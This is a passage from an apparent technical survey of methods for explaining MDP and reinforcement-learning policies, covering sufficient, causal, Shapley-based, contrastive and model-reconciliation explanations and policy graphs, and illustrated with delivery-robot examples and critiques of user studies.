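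*Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, a later workshop paper by the same team (Khan, Poupart and Black), acknowledges that the method can show an action is optimal for the specified probabilities and rewards but can't justify those probabilities and rewards. It also argues that experts should check the inputs to an MDP solver rather than how it reached its answer, because established theorems guarantee the calculation. That is sound advice for value iteration run to convergence, but no theorem gives the same guarantee for a search that tried each route only twice.

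Minimal sufficient explanations use only the policy and an environment model, so they omit how the agent found the action. They also omit how often the alternatives would lead to each outcome. Students kept asking for such comparisons, especially when they had preferred other courses.

### The features that fix a policy's output

An explanation can also point to the situation in which the agent acted. Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux, in *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning*, look for the features of the starting state that guarantee what a learned policy will do. A set of feature values $z$ explains action $a$ if

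$$\pi(s)=a\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ that agrees with } z$$

For a sequence of decisions, the policy must make the same decisions in the same order from every state that agrees with $z$. The explanation is minimal if dropping any feature would break this guarantee.

One example is a driver, Yvette, who has to use a toll road but has neither cash nor a pass. Her policy has four rules. If she has cash or a pass, or has already passed the toll gate, she drives towards her destination. Otherwise she drives to a cash machine. Once there, she withdraws cash if it is sunny and buys a pass online if it isn't. Today is a sunny Friday, so she drives to the machine, withdraws cash and drives on through the toll gate.

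The algorithm starts with the complete state and tries to remove one feature at a time. It can drop "Friday", because no other day would change any of her decisions. It then tries to drop "sunny". Her first decision would stay the same, since she would drive to the cash machine in any weather. But in the rain her second decision would be to buy a pass, so "sunny" has to stay. It is a reason for the sequence, although it isn't a reason for the first step. It also reveals a flaw in her policy, because in the rain she would drive to the cash machine unnecessarily before buying the pass online.

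When the policy is a neural network, the algorithm can't try every state, so it translates the network into constraints and uses a solver to search for a state that agrees with the remaining features but gets a different action. If no such state exists, the feature being tested can be removed. Selvey and colleagues prove that the solver can check a sequence one decision at a time, without a copy of the network for every step. If the remaining features guarantee the first action, and that action's effects are certain, then the features that hold afterwards are known, and the solver can test whether they guarantee the second action, and so on. This takes at most one check per feature per step.

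This made the method 5 to 10 times faster than the version with many copies, though it still handles only small problems. In one test domain, a robot carries up to 15 balls between two rooms. The method explained the policy's plans for 93% of these problems within four hours each, and most of the explanations used a quarter of the input. Explaining a 41-step plan took 1,442 calls to the solver. Networks not trained to be sparse were too large for the solver.

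For Khan and colleagues, a sufficient set of terms proves that an action is best, whereas a sufficient set of Yvette's features proves only that the policy will choose it. Suppose a developer turns the result of the unlucky search into a rule that always sends the delivery robot down the street. This rule has no minimal sufficient explanation of Khan and colleagues' kind, because the street isn't the best action. An explanation of Yvette's kind always exists, because the complete state is already sufficient, and for this rule the algorithm can remove every feature. The resulting empty set shows that the robot would have taken the street whatever the time, the weather or the parcel, but not that the corridor was better.

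There can be several minimal explanations, and the algorithm returns only one. If Yvette had both cash and a pass, either would explain why she drove straight to the toll gate, and which one the user sees would depend on the order in which the algorithm tries to remove features. A feature missing from the explanation may therefore still be a good reason. The sequence method assumes that actions have deterministic, unconditional effects, so it could explain the delivery robot's choice of route but not a whole trip on which the parcel might break.

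The solver has to read the network's weights, but it uses them only to find out what the policy does in every state. Two networks with different weights and the same policy would therefore have exactly the same minimal explanations, and so would a set of hand-written rules that produced that policy. This is unusual because methods that need the weights are normally the furthest from planner independence.

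### Sharing the credit between a timer and a sensor

Features that guarantee an action are either in the explanation or out of it. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, give each feature a share of the credit instead. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, treat the features $F$ of a state as players who together produce the probability of an action. If $v(C)$ is that probability when only the features in $C$ are known, the share of feature $i$ is

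$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big]$$

If the features are revealed one at a time in random order, a feature's share of the credit is the average change in the action's probability when that feature is revealed. This is the only way of dividing the credit that meets a short list of fairness conditions, including that the shares add up to the whole change in probability and that a feature gets no credit if it never changes the probability.

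The difficulty is in defining $v(C)$, because a policy gives actions for complete states but not for partial ones. Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car at a junction, where a road sign shows the direction of the destination and its distance. One version of the car follows the direction and ignores the distance. Another turns right if it sees either a sign pointing right or a distance of 10 miles. Both turn right when they see the whole sign. But direction gets a share of 0.5 and distance gets 0 in the first car, while each gets 0.25 in the second. Someone who has only seen the cars act on complete signs can't tell which set of shares is correct.

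Their general solution when some features are unknown is to set $v(C)$ to the average probability of the action over the states that the policy visits and that match the known features. Among all policies that use only those features, the resulting policy is closest to the original in mean squared error. Computing it requires the policy and a record or model of how often the policy visits each state, but nothing from the planner.

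However, averaging in this way can give credit to a feature that the policy never uses. Return to the robot that waters plants by a timer. Suppose the soil happens to be dry exactly when the timer has run out, which is half the time, and the robot waters if and only if the timer has run out. Knowing nothing, the explainer puts the probability of watering at 0.5. Either feature alone raises it to 1, because each reveals the other. The shares are then

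$$\phi_{\text{timer}}=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25,\qquad \phi_{\text{soil}}=0.25$$

The soil gets half of the credit although the robot ignores it. Beechey and colleagues also allow the explainer to fill in unknown features independently of the known ones. Knowing that the soil is dry then leaves the probability at 0.5, and the shares become 0.5 for the timer and 0 for the soil. These shares describe the robot correctly, but to compute them the explainer has to evaluate the policy on a run-out timer and wet soil, a combination that never occurs.

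So an explainer can discover the timer without opening the robot, if the timer is one of the features of the state and the explainer can query the policy in unusual states. Selvey and colleagues' method would find it too, because "the soil is dry" doesn't guarantee watering in a state where the timer still has an hour to run. They note that explanations could be shorter if the explainer ruled out impossible states. For this robot, ruling them out would make the soil as good an explanation as the timer, and the user could no longer tell which one the robot follows.

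A feature's influence on an action also differs from its influence on the result. In the road-sign example, the sign determines which way the car turns but not how far it travels, because the left and right routes are equally long. A passenger who learns only that the sign caused the right turn might well think that the turn affected the distance. Beechey and colleagues therefore calculate each feature's share separately for behaviour, outcomes and predictions of outcomes, and they criticize earlier uses of Shapley values for failing to distinguish these three.

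### Causes in the calculation

To explain why an agent with different rewards would have acted differently, the explainer needs to change the rewards and work out the consequences, because features of the state can't explain this. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) does this with structural causal models, which are sets of equations that show how each variable depends on others. To test whether a variable is a cause, the explainer sets it to a different value and recalculates everything that depends on it.

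They use two such models. In the first, the policy is fixed and the features of the state determine the action, so we can work out what the agent would have done in a different state. The second consists of the equations for solving the MDP, in which rewards and transition probabilities determine the values of states, and these values determine the action. With this model, we can work out what the agent would have done if the rewards or transition probabilities had been different.

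The definition of a cause has to deal with variables that make a difference only in combination. A set of variables $X$ is a weak cause of an action if $X$ has its actual value, the agent takes the action, and there is some set $W$ of other variables for which two things hold:

- Changing $X$ and $W$ together changes the action.
- Changing $W$, or any part of it, while $X$ keeps its actual value does not.

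$W$ can be empty, in which case changing $X$ is enough by itself. A weak cause is an actual cause if no proper subset of it is also a weak cause. An actual cause's responsibility is $1/(1+|W|)$, which falls as more other variables have to change before the cause matters.

The delivery robot prefers the street only when the penalty for damage is more than twice the reward for punctuality. Suppose the explainer considers penalties of 5, 10 and 15 and rewards of 6, 10 and 14. With the reward at 10, none of these penalties would change the route. If the reward drops to 6, the corridor still scores higher when the penalty stays at 10 (3.4 to 3.1), but the street scores higher when the penalty is 15 (2.85 to 2.4). The penalty is therefore a cause of taking the corridor, with the reward as $W$ and a responsibility of 1/2.

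That figure would be the same whether one combination of values had this effect or a hundred did. Mean RESP, the algorithm that Nashed and colleagues propose, takes an average instead. In one version it begins with an empty $W$ and makes it larger until the following score is above zero:

$$\rho(X)=\frac{1}{1+|W|}\cdot\frac1t\sum_w\frac{n_w}{|D(X)|}$$

Here $t$ is the number of settings $w$ that the algorithm tries for sets $W$ of that size, $|D(X)|$ is the number of values that $X$ can take, and $n_w$ is the number of those values that would change the action under setting $w$. Settings that change the action by themselves count as zero. For the penalty, the algorithm tries three settings of the reward, and only one of them allows one of the three penalty values to change the route. The score is therefore ½ × ⅓ × ⅓, or about 0.06.

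If the explainer adds 25 to the list of possible penalties, the penalty can change the route by itself and its score rises to 0.25, even though nothing about the robot or the site has changed. The same dependence appears in one of the paper's examples, where rewards could range only from −100 to 100. One goal's reward could not count as a cause partly because it was already at the maximum. A responsibility score therefore measures how easily a factor could have changed the decision, and the explainer must first decide what could have been different.

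Checking every combination soon becomes impossible, so Mean RESP samples combinations for larger problems. Sampling can miss a cause, but it doesn't produce false ones, because the score rises only when the algorithm finds a change that satisfies the definition. It rarely misses strong causes. With ten samples, the chance of missing a cause with a score of 0.5 is less than one in a thousand.

Mean RESP is closely related to Shapley values. Removing the factor $1/(1+|W|)$ from its sampled version gives an estimate of the Shapley value. In tests on 60 states from each of four simulated environments, including a lunar lander and a motorway, the top few features chosen by the different methods differed by roughly 10 to 20%. This difference is modest, but it matters when an explanation has room for only two or three features. Mean RESP can also score several variables together, and can score rewards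 and probabilities, which are not state features.

A simulated robot shows why a designer would want to know which rewards caused an action. The robot has to reach one of several goals before it breaks down, and it can stop for repairs. When each repair lost it a point, the rewards at two different goals were causes of its left turn at a certain junction. When the designers gave it 2 points for each repair instead, one of those rewards was no longer a cause, because the robot had learned to collect points forever by repairing itself repeatedly. The action at the junction and the list of state features were the same in both cases, so only the list of causes among the rewards revealed the mistake.

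These explanations require the explainer to have the environment model and the agent to have solved that model more or less correctly. The equations describe an ideal calculation, which value iteration carries out but a search that samples the street twice does not. The method cannot explain why the robot wrongly took the street, because the equations give the corridor as its action. Nashed and colleagues treat the requirement that the agent actually took the action as always satisfied, which is true as long as the equations produce the action being explained.

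The model with a fixed policy doesn't have this problem. It applies to both good and bad policies, including neural networks, but it can identify only features of the state as causes. Nashed and colleagues accept that the method can't answer questions about other rewards or probabilities for a network, because people can't interpret any representation of the world it may have. They add that neither model can explain chance outcomes. If a parcel breaks in the corridor, the method can explain why the robot was there, but not why this parcel broke when four out of five don't.

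### Which reasons people prefer

A decision can have many true reasons, so an explainer has to choose among them. Nashed and colleagues ran two online studies using short clips of a simulated car on a motorway. In the first, 189 people watched three clips and, after each one, ranked seven explanations by how well they would help someone understand the car. Four explanations came from the new framework and cited current features, rewards, transition probabilities or likely future states. The other three came from older methods, including minimal sufficient explanations.

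People preferred the new explanations to their older counterparts for current features, rewards and probabilities. They also preferred explanations that cited current features to those that cited rewards or probabilities. The researchers conclude that people prefer causal reasoning to rules of thumb, but the study doesn't quite establish this. In their example, the older explanation for a move to the right was only that the car had been in the left lane. The new one added that a collision in that lane was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. People may prefer the new one simply because it is complete. All seven explanations also had to fit the same "because" sentence, which probably left little room for the frequencies and comparisons that minimal sufficient explanations normally include. (The statistical test was designed for independent groups, although each person ranked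 all seven explanations, so the very small p-values deserve less weight than the order of preference.) The explanations about future states also aren't strictly causal, because they come from a shortcut that looks for the states contributing most to the expected value.

The second study tested whether the right reason to give depends on the listener's role. Some of its 199 participants imagined being passengers with no control over the car, and the others imagined being drivers who could take over by pressing a key. Each person watched eight clips, each with one explanation, and rated whether the explanation was necessary and how it affected their trust and understanding. Only explanations about future states produced a clear difference between the two roles (p = 0.005). Explanations that made people feel they understood the car usually also made them trust it more (correlation 0.68), but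 neither study tested whether people did understand it.

The people in the driver's role also said whether they would take control. In all three scenes, they were least likely to do so after an explanation that cited current features, and they seemed most likely to after one that cited rewards. The car drove the same way each time, so their readiness to intervene depended partly on which of several reasons they heard. The study didn't record whether taking over would have been the right decision.

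## Explanations that answer "why not something else?"

When a decision has several true reasons, the one worth giving often depends on what the user had expected. A customer who asks "why the corridor?" probably thought the robot would take the street. If they had expected it to wait for the rain to stop, they would need a different answer to the same question. People rarely ask why something happened when they expected it, so most why-questions involve a foil, the alternative the user had expected, even if the user doesn't name it. Contrastive explanations compare the agent's choice with the foil.

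The foil can be a set of plans. If a kitchen robot refuses to bake a cake and its owner asks why, the foil is the set of all plans that produce a cake. *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2025) therefore represents a contrastive question as a pair $\langle\pi,\Pi'\rangle$, where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\Pi'$ is the set of policies the user had in mind.

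### Two sources of surprise

Which explanation will help a puzzled user depends on whether they misunderstand the task or just can't do the calculation, and it is easy to address the wrong problem. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) describes a warehouse robot that puzzles a new employee by breaking off its work to visit a docking station. Telling the employee that the station recharges batteries won't help if they believe the battery is full. The action that looks odd may not be the one they have misunderstood. An employee who wrongly thinks a box is fragile, and knows that fragile boxes go to the station for inspection, will find it odd that the robot drives straight to the dispatch chute. Explaining the chute would not correct the employee's mistake, which is about the label on the box.

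### Comparing the choice with its rivals

For users who know the task but can't do the calculation, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, compare the agent's policy with other sensible policies on costs that have names. Their example is an indoor robot that tries to keep down its travel time, its collisions and its intrusiveness, which means driving through areas where people work. The total cost is a weighted sum of the named costs:

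$$C(s,a)=\sum_i k_i\,c_i(s,a),\qquad k_i>0$$

Let $J_i^\pi$ be the total amount of cost $i$ that policy $\pi$ can expect. For each cost in turn, the explainer looks for the policy $\pi'$ that does best on everything else while improving on this cost by at least $\delta_i$:

$$\min_{\pi'}\ \sum_{j\neq i}k_jJ_j^{\pi'}+k'_iJ_i^{\pi'}\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_i^{\pi'}\le J_i^{\pi}-\delta_i$$

The small weight $k'_i$ keeps cost $i$ in the objective even after the solver has met the limit. The result is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy improves one of its costs without making another worse. If $\delta_i$ is tiny, the alternative may be so similar to the original that the user learns nothing from comparing them, so the method can also treat a larger $\delta_i$ as a target that the solver may miss with a penalty. The solver considers only policies that always take the same action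 in the same state, because a policy that chooses actions at random is hard to describe.

The explainer then fills in a template that states what the alternative would improve, what it would worsen, and that the agent decided the improvement wasn't worth it. For the delivery robot, suppose a late parcel and a broken one each carry a penalty of 10, so that the expected penalty is 3 for the corridor and 4.5 for the street. The customer would read that taking the street would have cut the chance of damage from 0.2 to 0.05 but raised the chance of arriving late from 0.1 to 0.4. No route is more punctual than the corridor, so for lateness the customer would read only that the chance is already as low as possible. Unlike a minimal sufficient explanation, this one includes the street's figures, so a customer sending a vase can disagree with the trade-off.

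Sukkerd and colleagues tested the method on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 99 people, after excluding 7 who gave invalid answers. Each person received a list of prices, such as $1 for every second of travel, and judged in three scenarios whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. In half of the scenarios, the robot had planned with different priorities. Everyone saw the route on a map with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty people also saw one to three alternatives with explanations.

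The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times higher with the explanations (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). The paper's discussion overstates this by treating odds as probabilities and saying that participants were 3.8 times more likely to be correct. The effect is still large. The regression coefficients imply that a typical participant's chance of being right rose from about 68% to 89% when the robot shared their priorities, and from about 44% to 75% when it didn't. People without explanations did worse than chance when the robot's priorities differed from theirs, and they were no less confident.

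The cause of the improvement is less clear. Participants with explanations could use a calculator to work out the cost of each alternative and see whether it beat the robot's route, while the others had to find alternatives on the map themselves. A bare list of alternatives and their costs might have worked just as well as the sentences justifying the robot's choice.

A user can also supply the foil. In Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024), *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, a search-and-rescue robot looks for a target whose location it doesn't know, and the user draws the path they think it should have taken. In one simulation, finding the target was worth 500 and visiting a certain cell was worth 3. Once the user knew the target's location, a path through that cell to the target looked obviously better, and in that run it would have earned 334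 against the robot's 270. But averaged over the target's possible locations, the robot's policy was worth about 366 and the user's path about 150. The explainer calculates these values by multiplying the discounted frequency of each outcome by its reward, so it can also show the user that the robot's policy finds the target more than twice as often. The comparison is a little unfair to the user because a drawn path can't react to what the robot sees on the way, as Kraske and colleagues acknowledge.

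### Correcting the user's model

None of this helps a customer whose figures are wrong. In model reconciliation, which Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested on people, the explainer corrects the user's model of the task just enough for the agent's plan to look right. Let $M_H$ be the user's model, $E$ a set of corrections copied from the agent's model, and $M_H+E$ the user's model after those corrections. The explanation is complete if the agent's policy $\pi$ is optimal in the corrected model:

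$$V^{\pi}_{M_H+E}(s_0)=\max_{\pi'}V^{\pi'}_{M_H+E}(s_0)$$

A complete explanation is minimal if no other complete explanation is smaller or easier to communicate. In an MDP, its corrections can concern transition probabilities, rewards or the discount factor.

Suppose a customer believes that parcels sent by the street arrive on time with probability 0.9, when the true probability is 0.6, and that 10% of parcels sent through the corridor break, when 20% actually do. The customer's other beliefs are correct.

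| Corrections the customer has heard | Corridor | Street |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8.5 |
| The corridor breaks 20% | 7 | 8.5 |
| The street is on time 60% of the time | 8 | 5.5 |
| Both | 7 | 5.5 |

The customer expects the robot to take the street, and the smallest correction that changes this is the one about the street's punctuality. The explainer can stop there, leaving the customer to believe that the corridor breaks half as many parcels as it does. This doesn't matter if the only question is whether the robot chose well by its own standards. But if this customer counted a broken vase as a loss of 30 instead of 10, they would calculate 6 for the corridor and 4.5 for the street and let the robot go ahead, even though the corridor is really worth only 3 to them. Because a minimal explanation includes only what is needed to accept the decision, it can omit facts the customer would need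 to object to it.

A larger explanation can give the user every difference between the two models, which may be far too much. Another option is to correct only what concerns the actions in the plan, which shows that the plan will work but not that it is the best one. A later explanation can undo a minimal one, because the user may learn something that makes the earlier plan look bad again. Minimally monotonic explanations avoid this by including enough that no further correction could overturn them.

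Chakraborti and colleagues ran two studies with a simulated rescue robot whose human commander has an out-of-date map. In the first, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking changes on the commander's map. The 12 participants who had to make each plan look correct and optimal mostly marked every difference. The 10 who also had to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimal explanations. So people give minimal explanations when told to be brief, but don't seem to by default, at least when the maps are small. Many also added written comments, and some compared the plan's cost with that of likely foils, which suggests they didn't think map corrections were enough.

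In the other study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were optimal or merely workable. They won 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for explanations mostly judged correctly. However, the correct answer was "optimal" for every complete explanation, so anyone who trusted the robot would have scored well. The better evidence comes from maps where the explanation showed only that the plan would work. People also tended to answer correctly on those.

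Participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was already the best one on their own map and needed no correction. The scoring encouraged caution, but people may also have asked because they can't always recognize an optimal plan. The robot can try to avoid the need for explanations by doing what the commander expects, but this greatly increased the plan cost. The robot's own best plans averaged a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, while the plans that needed none had a cost of 16.

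All of this assumes that the explainer knows the user's model, which it usually doesn't. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues instead learn from other people's reactions which messages make an action unsurprising. They recruited 45 people to watch a warehouse robot with a full battery take a fragile box to the docking station, and removed 7 who found nothing surprising in the first clip. A decision tree trained on the rest predicted whether a step would surprise people, with a cross-validated score of 0.935. If people accepted nearly every step, though, a rule that never predicted surprise would also do well. The tree predicted that one message would be enough, that fragile boxes need inspection at the station. People could work out that this box must be fragile, so the learned explanation was shorter than the formal minimum.

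This method does not require the messages to be true. The paper points this out and notes the troubling resemblance between methods for producing useful explanations and methods for producing lies.

### Changing the environment until the agent does what was expected

An explainer can also leave the user's model as it is and experiment on the environment. The method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) requires knowing only what the observer expected the agent to do in some of the states. The explainer changes the environment, retrains the agent, and checks whether it now does what the observer expected.

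In their example, an observer expects a taxi to drive straight to its passenger, but it goes somewhere else first. The explainer removes the walls from the map and retrains the taxi, which still makes the detour. It then removes the need for fuel, and the retrained taxi drives straight to the passenger. The taxi had been going to the fuel station, and the observer may not have known that it needed fuel.

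Formally, let $\tilde\pi$ be the anticipated policy, $M'$ the changed environment and $\pi'$ the policy that the agent learns there. The functions $\phi$ and $\psi$ translate the original states and actions into those of $M'$. The explainer looks for a sequence of changes such that

$$\pi'(\phi(s))=\psi(\tilde\pi(s))\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ that } \tilde\pi \text{ covers}$$

and, among all such sequences, for the one that keeps $M'$ closest to the original. In the experiments, the distance was the number of single changes. For the delivery robot, making the street always punctual would raise its value to 9.5, and the robot would switch to it. Making parcels unbreakable would leave the corridor ahead by 9 to 6. So a customer who expected the street should hear about delays there, not about breakages.

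Searching through combinations of changes takes a lot of computation, because the number of combinations grows exponentially and each one needs a newly trained agent. Finkelstein and colleagues trained agents for at least 600,000 episodes in each of 12 environments. To save time, they started each round of training from the previous policy and tested changes in groups. For example, if letting the taxi drive through all the walls makes no difference, the walls don't need to be removed one by one. In one environment, an exhaustive search took more than seven times as long as the quickest version. The quickest version still had an 84% success rate in its worst environment.

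The observers in these experiments were programs that planned with part of the environment missing. The results therefore show that the method can find changes that produce the anticipated behaviour, but not that those changes match what a person had misunderstood. The method also isn't planner-independent, because the explainer has to run the agent's learning algorithm to find explanations, even though they mention only the environment.

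### Shortening the answer

A correct comparison can still be too long to follow. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati shorten it by explaining the decision in a simplified model of the task. The explainer turns the question into a threshold that the agent's policy meets and the foils don't, such as "no plan takes less than an hour". It then looks for the simplest model in which the threshold still rules out the foils. A simplification $f$ is sound if anything it rules out really is ruled out. For a threshold $\kappa$,

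$$f(M)\models\kappa\ \Rightarrow\ M\models\kappa$$

where $M\models\kappa$ means that $\kappa$ holds in model $M$. The way to achieve this is to simplify only in directions that make the task easier. If no plan gets you to the airport within an hour even when every train is on time, then no plan does so in reality.

The explainer can simplify the problem in four ways: drop features of the state, let the agent choose the outcome of any action that involves chance, replace the goal with a step that every successful plan must include, or remove actions that could never become available. Several of these help explain why the robot can't bake a cake. Even if its owner ignores the chance that the robot slips, the limits on how its arm moves, and everything that comes after making the batter, the robot still can't make batter because it has no whisk.

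The same method works for the delivery robot. Even if nothing ever broke in the street, the street would be worth only 10 × 0.6 = 6, less than the corridor's 7. The street's punctuality is therefore enough to show the customer why it is the worse route.

To test the method, the researchers recruited 180 people and divided them into six groups of 30. Everyone read a dialogue in which a traveller asks why a trip can't take less than an hour, and then answered a question about how to speed it up. One group saw the full model, which took 4,596 characters to describe, and another saw a version with all four simplifications, which took 1,493. The other four groups each saw a version with one simplification missing. Among those who answered correctly, people with the fully simplified model took 238 seconds on average, compared with 394 for people with the full model.

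The paper also reports a drastic drop in correct answers, from 22 with the simplified model to 18 with the full one, but the researchers had excluded more people from the full-model group. After they removed people who ran out of time or failed a check on whether they had read the instructions, 27 remained in the simplified group and 21 in the full-model group, so 81% and 86% answered correctly. Counting everyone who was removed as wrong gives 73% and 60%. People were clearly faster with the simplified model, but it isn't clear that they understood it better. Satisfaction was highest with the full model, at 90% against 85%, even though it took people the longest.

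Whether people shorten explanations in this way by themselves is the subject of Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*. They define an abstraction as a less constrained version of a problem, in which every plan that worked before still works. Let $\pi$ be the best plan, $\pi'$ the best plan that follows the user's suggestion, $\pi_\alpha$ and $\pi'_\alpha$ the corresponding plans after abstraction $\alpha$, and $K$ the cost of a plan. Two measures describe how well an abstraction explains the difference:

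$$\text{convergence}=1-\frac{|K(\pi_\alpha)-K(\pi'_\alpha)|}{|K(\pi)-K(\pi')|},\qquad \text{perturbation}=\frac{|K(\pi)-K(\pi_\alpha)|}{K(\pi)}$$

Suppose one truck needs 20 minutes and another needs 30 because the second is too heavy for a bridge. "It has to take a longer route" describes the difference without giving its cause. Without the weight limit, both trucks would need 20 minutes. Convergence would then be 1 and perturbation 0, so the weight limit explains the whole difference, and removing it leaves the original plan as good as before. If the trucks instead drove faster and their times fell to 15 and 20 minutes, convergence would be 0.5 and perturbation 0.25.

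Twenty people each explained eight differences between plans for deliveries, a satellite, a building project and a planetary rover. Of their 160 explanations, 151 (94%) corresponded to at least one abstraction, and 123 gave a cause instead of just describing the difference. The researchers extracted 265 abstractions, of which 159 (60%) removed the difference completely, and 127 of these also left the cost of the original plan unchanged. Only 71 of the 151 explanations used a single abstraction, contrary to the hypothesis that people would use just one.

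The 94% is probably too high, because the coders extracted abstractions even from explanations that only described the difference, so almost any remark about an extra step would count. A more useful finding is that 48 of the abstractions were irrelevant. For example, many people blamed a delay on the time it took to switch on a second satellite instrument, although the satellite could do this while doing something else. Human explanations are a reasonable guide to how long an explanation should be, but a poor standard for whether it is true.

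### When the choice does not follow from the model

Krarup and colleagues gave participants the best plan for each problem, so "the planner ran out of time" was never a correct answer. The automatic methods rest on a similar assumption, which Kraske and colleagues state most plainly. They write that model-based explanations assume that the policy is optimal and that the user's confusion doesn't come from the algorithm's limits. The researchers then treat a near-optimal policy as optimal, which is harmless only if the gap between the two is smaller than the difference being explained.

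None of these papers reports a test on an agent that chose badly because of a search limit or a training flaw, but their definitions show what would happen. For example, the delivery robot wrongly took the street because its search tried the corridor twice and two parcels broke. A customer given a trade-off explanation would read that the corridor would have cut the chance of arriving late from 0.4 to 0.1, but that this wasn't worth raising the chance of damage from 0.05 to 0.2. It was worth it, because the robot's penalties for lateness and damage are equal. The customer would wrongly conclude that the penalty for a broken parcel is more than twice the penalty for a late one.

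Model reconciliation can also persuade the customer that a mistake was the right decision, and this failure is harder to notice. If the customer's model is already correct, the method rightly finds no explanation. But suppose the customer wrongly thinks that the corridor is on time only 70% of the time and never breaks anything. They value it at 7 and expect the robot to take it. The explainer tells them that the corridor breaks 20% of parcels. Their estimate falls to 5, below the street's 5.5, so the formal condition holds. The correction is true and as small as possible, but if the explainer had also corrected the punctuality figure, the customer's estimate would have returned to 7 and they would still have preferred the corridor.

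A simple safeguard is to check first, in the explainer's own model, whether the agent's choice beats the foil.

Environment transforms include the planner, but they can still misattribute its failures. If the delivery robot's search is rerun after some irrelevant change, such as stopping the rain, it will probably not produce two breakages again, because the chance of that was only 0.04. If the robot now takes the corridor, the explainer will wrongly blame the rain. Running the search several times in the unchanged environment would reveal that the robot had been unlucky. A consistent flaw in training is harder to detect. Suppose the taxi explored too little to find a gap in a wall, while the observer knows about both the wall and the gap. If the explainer removes the wall, the retrained taxi drives straight to the passenger. The observer is then told about the wall, which they already knew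 about, but not that the taxi had failed to find the gap.

Sound simplification is better protected. No simplified model will justify taking the street, provided the explainer's model is accurate, because the corridor really is worth more and simplifications that only make the task easier can't make it look worse. Even so, a sound explanation needn't be the agent's reason. The kitchen robot may have refused to bake the cake because its planner failed to find a plan, and the explainer discovered the missing whisk afterwards. If there had been a whisk and the planner had run out of time, the robot would have refused in the same way, and the explainer would have found nothing to report to the owner.

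## Simplified copies and summaries of a whole policy

People who work beside a robot every day need to know what it usually does and when it does something else, as well as why it made a particular decision. The full policy contains this information, but in a large problem it covers more states than anyone could read, and a neural network doesn't list them. Explanation methods therefore replace the policy with something smaller, such as a graph with a few dozen nodes, a decision tree or a handful of video clips. All of these omit information, and readers usually can't tell what is missing.

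### Building a policy graph

Suppose one parcel in ten is fragile, and a delivery robot has learned to treat these parcels differently. The penalty for breaking an ordinary parcel is 10, as before, but the penalty for breaking a fragile one is 30. For fragile parcels, the corridor then has a value of 3 and the street 4.5, so the robot takes fragile parcels by the street and ordinary ones through the corridor.

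A co-worker who knows none of this can build a policy graph from a log of 100 trips. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, developed the approach for people who can't get much out of a robot's control code. They applied it to controllers that use hand-written rules as well as to ones from tabular and deep reinforcement learning. The construction has four steps:

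1. Choose some predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the situation, such as "the robot is at the depot" or "the parcel is fragile".
2. Replace every recorded state with the list of predicates that are true in it. States with the same list become one node.
3. For each node $s$, count how often the robot took each action $a$ and which node $s'$ came next.
4. Divide these counts by the number of visits to $s$:

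$$\hat P(s',a\mid s)=\frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s)}=\hat P(a\mid s)\,\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$$

The factor $\hat P(a\mid s)$ estimates the policy, and $\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$ estimates how the world responds. For the delivery robot, the log might give these figures:

| Node | Action | Next node | Count | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, ordinary | Enter corridor | Corridor, ordinary | 90 of 90 | 1 |
| Depot, fragile | Enter street | Street, fragile | 10 of 10 | 1 |
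| Corridor, ordinary | Drive on | Customer, on time | 81 of 90 | 0.9 |
| Corridor, ordinary | Drive on | Customer, late | 9 of 90 | 0.1 |
| Street, fragile | Drive on | Customer, on time | 6 of 10 | 0.6 |
| Street, fragile | Drive on | Customer, late | 4 of 10 | 0.4 |

To answer "when do you take the street?", Hayes and Shah's method separates the nodes where the robot takes the street from those where it doesn't, and looks for the shortest logical rule that tells them apart. Here the rule is "when the parcel is fragile".

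The answer depends on somebody having thought of the right predicates. Without "fragile", the depot becomes a single node from which the robot takes the corridor with probability 0.9 and the street with probability 0.1, and a reader might well conclude that the robot sometimes takes a wrong turn. But adding predicates leaves fewer observations for each node, which makes its probabilities less reliable, as Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Intention-aware policy graphs*. The 0.6 for the street is already based on only ten trips. The graph also has no entry for a fragile parcel in the corridor, because the robot never took one there, so a user who asks "why not the corridor?" can't find out from the graph that it would have been worse.

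### Letting an algorithm group the states

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) automates the grouping. Building its abstract policy graph requires the policy, a value function and a set of observed transitions. These transitions can come from the agent's training record, as long as the explainer discards those where the finished policy would choose a different action.

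The algorithm starts by sorting states according to the action that the policy takes in them. Within each group $c$, it then measures how much each yes-or-no feature $f$ matters to the value:

$$I_f(c)=\big(q_{f0}-q_{f1}\big)\sqrt{p_{f0}\,p_{f1}}$$

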